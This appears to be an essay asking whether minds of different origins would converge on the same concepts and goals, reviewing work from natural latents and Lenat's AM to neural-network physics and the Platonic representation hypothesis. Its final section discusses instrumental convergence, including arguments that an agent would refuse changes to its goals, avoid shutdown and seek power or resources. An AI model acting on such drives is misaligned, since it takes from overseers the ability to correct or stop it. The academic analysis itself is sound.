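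Minds with too little memory to predict as well as possible can have several equally good sets of concepts available to them. Suppose a planet has three kinds of weather, and each day's weather has a 0.8 probability of lasting into the next day and a 0.1 probability of changing to each of the other two kinds. The best predictor remembers which of the three came last. A mind that can keep only one yes-or-no fact about the last day has to treat two of the kinds as one. It can merge any of the three pairs, and by symmetry each choice reduces accuracy by the same amount. Three such minds could therefore settle on three different concepts.

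### When hidden variables must match

People often explain what they observe with something they can't observe directly, such as air pressure or a disease. Statisticians call these latent variables. Two minds could make identical predictions using different latent variables, so matching predictions do not guarantee that one mind can translate its concepts into the other's.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies when translation is guaranteed. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts, a condition called mediation. Once you know the variable's value, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. Alice's variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means you can work out its value from either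 part alone.

They prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts share, including the value of Alice's variable. It is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Either one trivially explains the connection, so each alone must determine Alice's variable. If both agents use natural variables, each variable determines the other.

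Pressure is a natural latent between two accurate barometers in the same harbour, because each one shows the pressure and neither adds anything once you know it. In the sailor's case, pressure explains the connection between the needle and the storm, but it isn't a natural latent, because a storm doesn't reveal the pressure. Of the 31 storms, 7 come on days when the pressure is not low. An alien that sorted days only into stormy and calm would predict the same needle readings and storms as we do, but would have no concept that determined the pressure.

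Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result tolerates small errors. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, and each batch nearly always shows which side is more common. Someone who sees one batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. A fair coin flip has one bit. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

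Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. This is a large assumption for Minsky's purposes, because the original question was partly whether aliens would divide the world as we do. Wentworth and Lorell do connect their result with limited resources. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so their unproven intuition is that systems that can pass only a little information between observing and predicting will use one.

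Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) makes a similar argument based on the effort of looking things up. Abram Demski's review of the paper, *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode a body of information in full. Condensation instead sorts information into pieces so that one can answer a typical question by retrieving only a few of them, as *Condensation and relevance* explains.

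If two messages of 100 bits each have 60 bits in common, a single file can hold both in 140 bits, but you have to read all of it even if you want only one message. With a separate file for each message, you read 100 bits to get one but 200 to get both. With three files, one for the shared 60 bits and one for the remaining 40 bits of each message, you read 100 bits to get one message and 140 to get both, which is the least possible in each case.

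Eisenstat's main result, which he calls the objectivity theorem, is that if two ways of organising the same data both come close enough to this ideal, they must use approximately the same pieces. *Elementary condensation* describes this, roughly, as meaning that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. Of the results so far, this is the closest to Minsky's view that minds divide up the world to save effort. However, it applies to agents that describe the same observed variables, and it counts the bits they retrieve, not the time they need to find a good arrangement.

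### Scarcity and success

Minsky argues that limited resources lead minds to the same ideas. The two theorems about policies instead assume success in a shared environment. They set no limit on an agent's memory or time, so they apply equally to an agent with unlimited amounts of both.

A mind with little memory and a narrow task should store a simple rule instead of a causal model when both lead to the same decisions. If nothing disturbs a sailor's barometer, the sailor can store the rule "stay in when the needle reads low" in a single bit. A model that includes air pressure requires storing several probabilities and doesn't improve the sailor's decisions.

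The case for a causal model is stronger when an agent has to cope with many different disturbances. Twenty variables with two values each allow 4²⁰ combinations of local interventions, or about 1.1 trillion, and no small memory could hold a separate response to each. If every variable has at most three direct causes, a causal model needs no more than 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities. This resembles Minsky's argument that minds need objects because they can't remember every combination of features. Saving this much memory makes a causal model very attractive, but it doesn't prove that no other compact method would work.

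The theorems also don't show that the agent has anything like a symbol for a cause. Richens and colleagues prove that a model is encoded in the policy, but say this doesn't mean the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term "world model" is ambiguous, since any policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. Minsky's aliens would need more than an implicit model to talk to us about causes.

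Minsky could reply that his aliens are capable by definition, since they can build spaceships. Their engineers would have to cope with many changes and pursue long sequences of subgoals, so we can reasonably expect them to know a great deal about causes. But this expectation comes from their competence and covers only the environment they share with us. We could expect them to know how metals melt and how orbits work, but not what causes storms on Earth.

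An agent's goals also affect what it must learn. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility, so an agent in the same harbour that cared only about the tides might never learn that low pressure brings storms. The same causal model can also serve opposite goals. A sailor who wanted to meet storms could use it to choose the days when a sailor avoiding them would stay in harbour.

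## Experiments with programs and networks that learn

Theorems about successful agents do not show which ideas a learner would reach first. Experiments can address this more directly, because the experimenter knows what a program started with and can rerun it from a different starting point. Minsky cites one such program, AM, which he says discovered many principles of arithmetic through an evolutionary search.

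### AM's route to numbers

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) tried to automate the invention of mathematical concepts. He gave the program 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality and ways of combining operations, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. He chose concepts that he thought a four-year-old might have, so he left out numbers and proof, but he admits that the heuristics were those of a sophisticated adult.

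Each concept had about 25 slots, such as definition, examples and generalisations, most of them empty at first. AM kept a list of tasks, each to fill or check one slot. It ranked the tasks by the reasons in their favour and carried out the top one. A heuristic could add tasks to the list or create a new concept. One heuristic suggested loosening a test when ten times as many things failed it as passed it.

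AM had little time or memory. It spent about 18 seconds on a typical task, so a run of 200 tasks took an hour of computing time, and the run ended when space ran out. Lenat lists the tasks from one unusually good run, in which AM reached numbers as follows:

1. It looked for pairs of equal structures and found very few.
2. It loosened the definition of equality in several ways. One result was the relation "same size".
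3. A heuristic called Canonize looked for a standard form, such that two structures have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T).
4. AM restricted its existing operations to these collections of Ts. Joining two collections gave addition, and removing one from another gave subtraction.

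Apart from the choice of symbol, these are the rows that an A-machine writes. Lenat gave them the name "Numbers".

In the same run, AM reached multiplication in three ways. It made one copy of a collection for each member of another and joined the copies, so that TTT and TT gave six Ts. It also replaced each member of one collection with a copy of the other and merged the results, which is nearly the same construction. The third way was to add a number to itself repeatedly. AM detected that all three operations gave the same results, as the sparseness principle would predict.

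AM reversed multiplication to get factorisations, and then divisors. It grouped numbers by how many divisors they had, and found that the group with exactly two, the prime numbers, was worth further study. It then conjectured, without proof, that every number has exactly one factorisation into primes.

### How much of arithmetic was already there

Lenat's help makes AM's achievement harder to judge. During the run he supplied efficient procedures for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. He also named the results, and a name can imply more than the program found. He called one of AM's conjectures Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By the definitions in the list of tasks, AM had found only that every even number is the sum of any number of primes. This is trivial, because 2 is prime and any even number is a sum of 2s.

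He also ran altered versions of AM. When he gave every starting concept the same initial importance rating, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. When he added the operation that forms all pairs from two sets, AM used it to find multiplication earlier. When he removed equality, AM never rediscovered it or reached numbers, and spent its time on dull results about kinds of list.

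Removing equality, one of AM's 115 starting concepts, stopped the program from finding numbers. This is a problem for Minsky, because if almost any search would reach numbers, the removal should only have delayed AM. Lenat suspected that a much longer run would have made up for the loss, but he had only about an hour of computing time per run. With so little time, whether AM found arithmetic depended on the concepts it started with.

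Haase (1987) partly rebuilt AM and, in *Discovery Systems*, examined its step from sets to numbers. He found that AM used the heuristic Canonize only once, for this step. Canonize could recognise only a handful of ways to sort lists into groups, and it could do nothing further with the collections of Ts it produced. It therefore appears more like a device suited to this particular discovery than a general method of discovery.

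Others found it hard to judge such points from Lenat's thesis. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They used it as an example of artificial intelligence research that is a poor basis for further work because its theoretical content is unclear.

The diagnosis most damaging to Minsky's argument came from Lenat himself. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that the way AM represented concepts was crucial to its success. AM stored them as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with mathematical roots, so a small change to one mathematical definition often produced another mathematical definition. For example, Lisp programmers usually define two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal. If the first test is dropped, the procedure checks only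 whether the lists run out together, which means they have the same size. AM also produced the generalisation that drops the second test and compares only the first elements.

In algorithmic information theory's terms, numbers had low complexity *given* Lisp's definition of equality. AM therefore shows that arithmetic is easy to reach from set theory as Lisp expresses it, but not that it is easy to reach from whatever an alien starts with. Lenat similarly remarks in his thesis that visiting aliens might have a different mathematics because their experiences could be so different, and he concludes that no concepts are absolutely primitive.

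### Learners that change their own language

AM's language stayed fixed, but a learner can also improve the language it searches in. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that does this by alternating between three phases. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve its tasks. In one "sleep" phase, it adds pieces that recur in its solutions to its language as new functions. In the other, it generates practice programs in the current language and trains a neural network to recognise which functions a task is likely to need.

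Reusing old solutions can change which ideas are simple, because adding a function to a language has a large effect on program length. In a language with ten equally likely symbols, each symbol takes about 3.3 bits, so a piece of six symbols takes about 20. If the piece becomes an eleventh symbol, it takes about 3.5. A program that uses it twice becomes about 33 bits shorter, which is slightly more than the A-machine's estimated 31-bit lead over the Fibonacci counter.

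Tested on eight domains, the system rediscovered standard tools of functional programming and some laws of physics, including Newton's and Coulomb's. Its new functions are valuable because search time is limited, and without them it could not find the longer solutions in time. This supports Minsky's claim that minds need to treat a complicated idea as a single item and build on it. But people chose both the first functions and the tasks. Two such learners with different tasks would add different functions, and each addition would make some ideas easier to reach than others, so their languages could become increasingly different.

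A system that invents concepts also needs a way to decide which ones deserve more work. Lenat wrote AM's standards of interest by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents EvoAbstract, a method for learning such standards. It uses a large language model to write programs that rate how interesting a concept is, and improves them by testing them in FERMAT, an environment for building mathematical theories. In elementary number theory and finite fields (finite number systems that allow division), the learned programs led to significantly better concept discovery than hand-written ones.

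Such a system could be very useful to mathematicians but is poor evidence about aliens. A language model is trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so the programs it writes are likely to favour what people already find interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) studies the taste of human mathematicians so that discovery systems can select results to match it. When these systems rediscover prime numbers, the result may reflect human preferences rather than a limit that all minds share.

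### Many networks learn the same physics

A cleaner test would give learners the same data without teaching them any human theory, then compare the theories they form. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) did this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* with many copies of a neural network called MASS, each standing in for a scientist. The copies had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, or seeds.

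For each physical system, such as a pendulum, a small network learns a function S of an object's position x and velocity y. A final layer, which all the systems share, predicts the object's acceleration from S. This layer adds up terms, and each term contains one of four quantities: x, y, or the rate at which S changes with x or with y (written S_x and S_y). A term may also multiply this quantity by one or two factors from a list of six, which are the second derivatives S_xx, S_xy and S_yy and their inverses. This makes

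4 + (6 × 4) + (6 × 6 × 4) = 172 possible terms.

A theory, in this experiment, consists of the function S for each system and the weights on the 172 terms.

Physicists have two standard theories of this form. The Hamiltonian approach sets S to kinetic energy plus potential energy, while the Lagrangian approach sets it to kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, the kinetic energy is y²/2, the potential energy is x²/2 and the true acceleration is −x. The Hamiltonian rule, −S_x, gives −x. The Lagrangian rule,

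(S_x − S_xy × y) / S_yy,

also gives −x, because S_x is −x, S_xy is 0 and S_yy is 1. The data about a spring therefore cannot decide between them.

Fu and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 steps at a time and penalised it for using many terms. The penalty was not very strict, and one network that saw only the spring still spread its prediction over 42 significant terms, although the single term −x would have been enough. Most of these terms were redundant because, when S contains only squares and products of x and y, its second derivatives are constants, so many terms are just multiples of x.

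More varied data simplified the theories. The researchers first trained the networks on data from a spring, then added a pendulum, an orbiting body and a spring that obeys special relativity. In one network, the number of significant terms for the original spring fell from 20 to 6 as the other systems were added, and the network used nearly the same terms for all four. Some networks failed altogether when a new system was added, because their theories had suited only the earlier ones. Others that had failed on an easy system recovered after training on harder ones.

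### What the networks agreed about

To measure agreement, Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of the four systems separately. They reduced each network's 172 terms to the one combination that accounted for most of the variation. This combination was strongly correlated across networks, so they concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the paper's appendix, the combination corresponds mainly to the true acceleration in these simple systems. If networks predict acceleration accurately, their predictions must be similar, so a high correlation shows that the networks are all accurate but doesn't show that they share the same explanation.

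In a second test, the researchers compared the functions S themselves. They fitted each S with a multiple of kinetic energy plus a multiple of potential energy, and called the theory Hamiltonian if the two multiples had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. After training on the spring alone or the spring and pendulum together, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. When the researchers added the harder systems, most became Lagrangian.

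The networks agreed on one theory early on, although both theories predicted equally well at that stage. Simplicity does not explain their choice, because S needs only one term, S_x, in either theory, with a weight of −1 in one and +1 in the other. A more likely reason is that all the networks shared a design and a training method. A different design might have favoured the other sign.

The later switch has a more definite cause. In units where the speed of light is 1, a mass on a relativistic spring accelerates at −x(1 − y²)^(3/2), which is about −0.65x at half the speed of light. The Lagrangian −√(1 − y²) − x²/2 gives this answer. The Hamiltonian rule gives −x, because it is designed for momentum and the networks received velocity, which is no longer proportional to momentum at such speeds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is not very surprising, because the Hamiltonian cannot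 fit well in the coordinates they chose. They suggest letting networks learn their own coordinates in future experiments.

They also checked how closely the networks' terms could reproduce the two terms in the Lagrangian rule. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the match for a double pendulum was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic spring, the scores were 0.9999 and 0.9995, too close to distinguish the theories much. The authors infer that there may be no third description of classical mechanics among the theories MASS could express. This is little evidence about theories that do not start from a function S. People chose that starting point because it had already worked in physics.

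The order of training also affected which terms the networks used. Networks that began with the spring relied heavily on terms containing x, while those that began with harder systems made more use of S_x and y. If the order of a few training systems can have this effect, two species with different histories might well express the same physics differently.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

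A network can tend towards simple behaviour even if nobody penalises complexity, as a single artificial neuron demonstrates. The neuron takes two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. It can carry out 14 of the 16 possible rules for two such inputs. If we draw its three numbers at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, we can use geometry to calculate the probability of each rule.

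| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
| Yes if the first input is yes | 4.8% |
| Yes if neither input is yes | 4.2% |
| Yes if the first input is yes and the second is no | 3.5% |
| Yes if both inputs are yes | 1.5% |

The other eight rules repeat the last four values. The two constant rules, which are the simplest, together have more than half of the probability.

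Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a general bound for this kind of effect in 2018. If a fairly simple procedure turns random settings into outputs, the probability of an output x satisfies, approximately,

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, based for example on how well x compresses. The constants a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand. The bound resembles the coding theorem, but it applies to procedures much weaker than a universal computer. It limits only how likely an output can be, so complicated outputs must be rare but simple ones need not be common.

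In 2025, Chris Mingard, Louis and colleagues measured how this bias affects networks that learn yes-or-no functions. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ functions, nearly all of them complicated. They varied the strength of the bias by changing how the networks started out, and found that networks generalise well from structured data when the bias towards simple functions is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of complicated ones.

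Like the coding theorem, this result helps Minsky by showing that an unplanned search can favour simple results. Many physical systems whose settings determine their behaviour by a simple rule might share the tendency. But the bias does not come from a shortage of time or memory, since very large networks have it too. It also depends on how one codes the inputs, much as a measure of simplicity depends on the choice of reference machine. The rules "both" and "neither" in the table differ only in which input value means yes, but "neither" is nearly three times as likely. If one coded the inputs as 1 and −1, the two would be equally likely.

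### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A network's representation of an item is the list of numbers it assigns to that item, and related items usually get similar lists. The researchers report that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model become more alike in which items they give similar lists.

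The main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, it takes the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to pictures among the ten, the picture scores 0.3. The two models' score is the average over all pictures. With 1,000 other pictures to choose from, chance alone would give 0.01.

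They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- A model that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than one that has to do a few.
- A larger model is more likely to find a representation close to the best one, so if there is a best one, larger models should approach it together.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

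Only the third reason resembles sparseness. The second is nearly the opposite of Minsky's argument, because it predicts that minds will agree more as their resources grow.

### What the models might be converging on

It is unclear what a shared model of reality would be. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align, but rejects the Platonic explanation because Huh and colleagues identify reality with a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations can't converge to this distribution, since it isn't itself a representation.

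Huh and colleagues do offer something more specific. In their idealised account, how closely a model associates two events a and b matches

log₂ ( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ),

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If 10% of scenes contain a boat, 20% contain water and 8% contain both, chance would put them together in 2% of scenes. The ratio is 4, so the value is 2 bits. On a planet where boats slid over ice, the value would be different. Even if every learner converged on these values, learners on different planets would converge on different ones wherever their surroundings differed. Like the theorem about natural latents, the account also presupposes that minds divide up the world in the same way.

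The strength of the hypothesis also depends on what counts as the same representation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the claim as convergence "up to some transform". Agreement is remarkable if the transform may only rotate and rescale the lists of numbers, but not if it may be any reversible function, because then any two representations that give each item a unique list count as the same. Similarly, whether a Fibonacci counter and a binary counter are doing the same thing depends on which translations between their codes are allowed.

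*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't establish that two models represent the same thing, because they can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain state occurs whenever it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at night". The paper recommends looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

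### Random agreement in large networks

Measures of similarity can also rise for reasons unrelated to the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) as suggesting that some of the apparent convergence may reflect chance correlations, more of which are possible in larger networks.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Centred kernel alignment is a common measure that compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. If two models give each of n pictures a list of d random numbers, the simplest version of the measure has an average of about

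d / (n + d).

For 1,000 pictures, the expected score is 0.09 with 100 numbers per picture, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 4,000. So models with nothing in common seem to converge as they get wider. The expected score for nearest neighbours stays at 0.01 at any width, because random lists of neighbours overlap only by chance.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better-performing models tend to be more similar only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours. Width alone would not produce this trend in that measure, so the models probably do agree to some extent. But they may agree only about which few items are closest to each other, not about the overall arrangement of everything they know. For example, two minds could both put wolves next to dogs and still organise the rest of the living world differently.

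Shared data could explain much of the agreement that remains. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so pictures and captions both reflect human interests. Comparing models with brains does not remove the problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and models share one ideal representation, whatever brings models closer to it should also bring them closer to brains. This prediction is worth testing, but the brains are human and the models learn from human language, so a match could come from that human source rather than from the structure of reality.

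### Telling scarcity from shared origins

An experiment could isolate Minsky's mechanism by varying the learners' time and memory independently of how much their starting languages, designs and data differ. For example, half the learners could start with Lisp and half with cellular automata, with several budgets of time and memory tested in each group. If scarcity drives convergence, the two groups should become more alike as budgets tighten. If shared origins drive it, learners should resemble their own group more than the other group at every budget.

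The existing experiments vary only parts of this design. Lenat changed AM's concepts but not its language. Fu and colleagues changed the seeds but kept the design, and their early trials with other designs were much less stable. They also varied the size of the networks and found, in preliminary results, that larger ones agree more. Huh and colleagues report the same trend for vision and language models.

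Minsky could accept these findings, because he never claimed that the smallest minds agree most. Searches have to run long enough to reach the A-machines before they can converge on them, so agreement might increase with resources at first. His argument implies only that minds with the resources for complicated alternatives will have less reason to settle on the same ideas. No experiment so far has shown agreement falling at that level of resources. Larger networks agree more, but they usually have more training as well as more capacity, so their greater agreement may come from doing the task better.

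## Arguments about shared subgoals and final goals

The experiments with learning programs concern what minds come to believe. Whether limited minds would also come to want the same things depends on how closely an agent's goals are tied to its intelligence. Bostrom gave the best-known answer, that intelligence and goals can vary almost independently.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the normal way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on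 that, but argues that the man could still be a brilliant planner, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

Not every goal can be combined with every level of intelligence, because a very complicated goal takes memory to store and an agent that badly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, therefore defends a narrower thesis, which leaves out goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that can pursue any reward. AIXI needs too much computing power to exist, but we can imagine one that has some goal G and tries to design a real machine that will pursue G efficiently. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have G must believe that this designer would fail, and that a wealthy society with a million years and a strong incentive would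 fail too. For most goals this is very hard to believe, so the narrower thesis is probably true.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents could exist. Armstrong makes no claim about how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent, and Bostrom notes that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may still be hard to build. Resource limits could therefore strongly favour some goals without contradicting the thesis. If goals came from a simplicity prior, a goal that takes 20 bits to describe would be about a million times as likely as one that takes 40, yet both would be possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an artificial mind that counts grains of sand than one with human values.

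### Subgoals that serve most final goals

The case that minds would share subgoals is stronger than the case that they would share final goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. In his version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some things make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably seek them. Armstrong lists power, greater intelligence and the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability. He compares them to the political philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want.

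Bostrom also counts keeping one's final goals as a shared subgoal. Suppose an agent that wants to count sand could take a drug that would make it care only about the digits of pi. If it took the drug, less sand would get counted, so it has a reason to refuse. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals can matter more to a software agent than its own survival, because a copy with the same goals could carry on the work.

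The reasoning resembles Minsky's economics principle, since it also starts from what is useful for almost any purpose. But minds that share a subgoal may have more reason to quarrel than minds that share an idea, because two species can't both build with the same tonne of iron, whereas both can use the same arithmetic at the same time.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It models the world as a finite set of states. An agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The best policy collects the most reward over time, counting later rewards for less. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

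Suppose a traveller comes to a fork. The left road leads to one town, and the right road leads to a junction from which she can reach any of three others. She will settle permanently in the town she chooses, and she is patient enough to ignore the journey. We know nothing about her tastes, so we draw her reward for each town independently from the same distribution. If the four rewards are all different, each town is equally likely to have the highest, so the right road is best three times in four. If it led to 99 towns instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

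Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ].

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards with the best policy, and E is the average over random reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the traveller's power is 1/2 on the left road, the average of one draw. At the junction it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

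The paper proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make options valuable under most reward functions. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. Shutdown leaves the agent with one outcome, like the left road, while staying active usually leaves it with several.

"Most" here refers to rearrangements of the rewards, not to the agents we are likely to meet. A traveller who loves the town on the left will go left every time. Foresight also matters, because if γ is 0, the agent looks only at the next stop on each road, and with random rewards it is equally likely to prefer either. A mind with too little time to plan ahead would therefore have less reason to keep its options open.

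### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. He accepts that such an agent will tend to favour choices that leave it with more choices later. But he argues that random desires don't lead to most of the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, and that assuming random desires gives only weak support to predictions that an intelligent machine would seize power.

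Resources illustrate why the objection has force. An agent with ten tonnes of grain does not have every option that an agent with one tonne has. It could throw nine tonnes away, but a world with nine tonnes of discarded grain is a different state from one where the agent never had them. If rewards are assigned at random to complete states of the world, there is no reason to expect the richer agent's outcomes to be better on average, and it isn't even clear that the richer agent has more possible outcomes.

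The answer also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the traveller cares only about climate, and the three towns on the right all have the same climate, she has in effect one option on each side. The right road is then best half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. Similarly, the choice of programming language can change which program is shortest.

Gallow's objection therefore works well against deriving shared subgoals from ignorance about what agents want, but less well against the argument from physics. Making, moving, measuring or calculating anything takes energy and materials, so an agent that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi would both want fuel. We can see this without assigning random rewards to agents. The claim about resources is fairly secure for agents with large, long-term projects, but it needn't hold for an agent that wants only to sit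 in one place and be left alone.

### Whether smarter minds have simpler goals

None of this restricts final goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made the most direct attempt to apply simplicity to them. He offers it as his version of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and does not claim to endorse it in full. The argument is that minds find shorter ways to represent what they know as they become more intelligent. An agent also has to represent its goals, so those will become simpler too. The simplest goals might amount to filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to us. If the trend continued, very intelligent minds of different origins would all want something of this kind.

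One reply is that the argument confuses two kinds of representation. A better theory of the world lets an agent describe its goal in fewer words, but the goal can stay the same. Ngo answers that goals and beliefs are not clearly separate. When people want something, they often seem to hold a deep belief that it would be good. He also finds that his own mind tries to simplify his moral aims much as it simplifies his beliefs.

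A mind can compress a goal by describing it more briefly or by replacing it with a simpler one. Suppose a mind wants to keep a thousand particular lakes clean. It might discover that these are exactly the lakes above a certain height, which gives it a shorter description of the same goal. Or it might conclude that it really cares about clean lakes in general, which is even shorter to describe but includes lakes that were not on the list. Only the second change gives the mind a new goal, and a mind can be good at prediction without making that change.

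Bostrom identifies a way scarcity could cause such a change. If part of an agent's goal takes more effort to store or process than it is likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete it. For example, suppose remembering a rule about frozen seas takes one unit of effort a year. If the rule makes a difference of 100 units once in a thousand years, it is worth only 0.1 units a year, and the agent should drop it. Limited memory can therefore change final goals, but the agent deletes the parts it seldom uses, and those depend on its surroundings. A species on a warm planet would drop a rule about frozen seas that a species on an icy planet would keep.

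Greater intelligence also seems unlikely to make goals simpler overall. A more intelligent animal may represent each thing more briefly, but it also represents more things. Dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms, and people have more complex goals than dogs. Some mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. This pattern goes against the predicted trend toward simpler goals, though it covers only organisms that evolved on one planet and might not hold for much more powerful minds.

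Even if the trend were real, minds might not agree on which goal is simplest. A mind that thinks mainly in terms of physical objects might settle on a tiny physical pattern, while one that thinks mainly in terms of computations might prefer some property of algorithms. A simple goal also need not be a good one. "Make as many copies of this pattern as possible" is very short, but a mind that fully pursued it would leave no resources for anyone else.

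### Goals that change with understanding

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects the idea that all intelligent minds approach a single final goal, because she thinks even perfect reasoning leaves some things open, including how much a mind values each outcome and what it believes about questions that no evidence can settle. But she also rejects a strong form of orthogonality, according to which giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another, apart from the difficulty of achieving the goal itself.

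Her main reason is that agents state their goals in terms of what they think exists. Someone who wants to save souls but comes to believe that souls don't exist has to give up the goal or reinterpret it. More intelligent agents are less likely to have goals that depend on mistaken beliefs about what exists. Taylor adds that a goal takes fewer bits to specify if it reuses concepts the mind already has for other purposes, so some pairings of minds and goals are more natural than others.

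She also argues that one can't neatly divide an agent into beliefs and values. Suppose a hiker thinks there is a 20% chance of a storm. A tent is worth 10 points to her in a storm, and carrying it costs her 1 point on a calm day. The expected value of taking it is

(0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2.

A second hiker puts the chance of a storm at 50%, but a tent is worth only 4 points to him in a storm and costs him 1.6 on a calm day. For him the expected value is

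(0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 1.6) = 1.2.

If all their other values for storms and calm days differ in the same proportions, the two people will pack the same things. One thinks a storm is more likely and the other cares more about staying dry, but nobody could tell which is which from what they pack.

Taylor makes a good case that goals and understanding affect each other, though she doesn't claim to prove it. But people who valued gold before they knew any chemistry still valued it afterwards, so learning doesn't always change a goal. When it does, minds that began with different goals may change them in different ways. If she is right, intelligent aliens would have few goals based on false theories, which rules out some final goals but leaves a great many.

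### Arguments from consistency

Other philosophers have argued that reason leads every agent to good values in particular. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who held in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any goal, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant others the same right. But an agent that wants to count sand needn't claim a right to anything. It can want freedom so that the sand gets counted, and accept that others want freedom for their own reasons, without contradicting itself.

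Steve Petersen, another philosopher, relies on a different kind of coherence. He considers a superintelligence whose final goals are too complex for anyone to write down, so it has to learn them. To do so, it must reason about what its goals are and make them fit together. It would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, since it already has to take account of the goals of its future selves. Petersen thinks its reasoning could therefore extend to other agents and become ethical.

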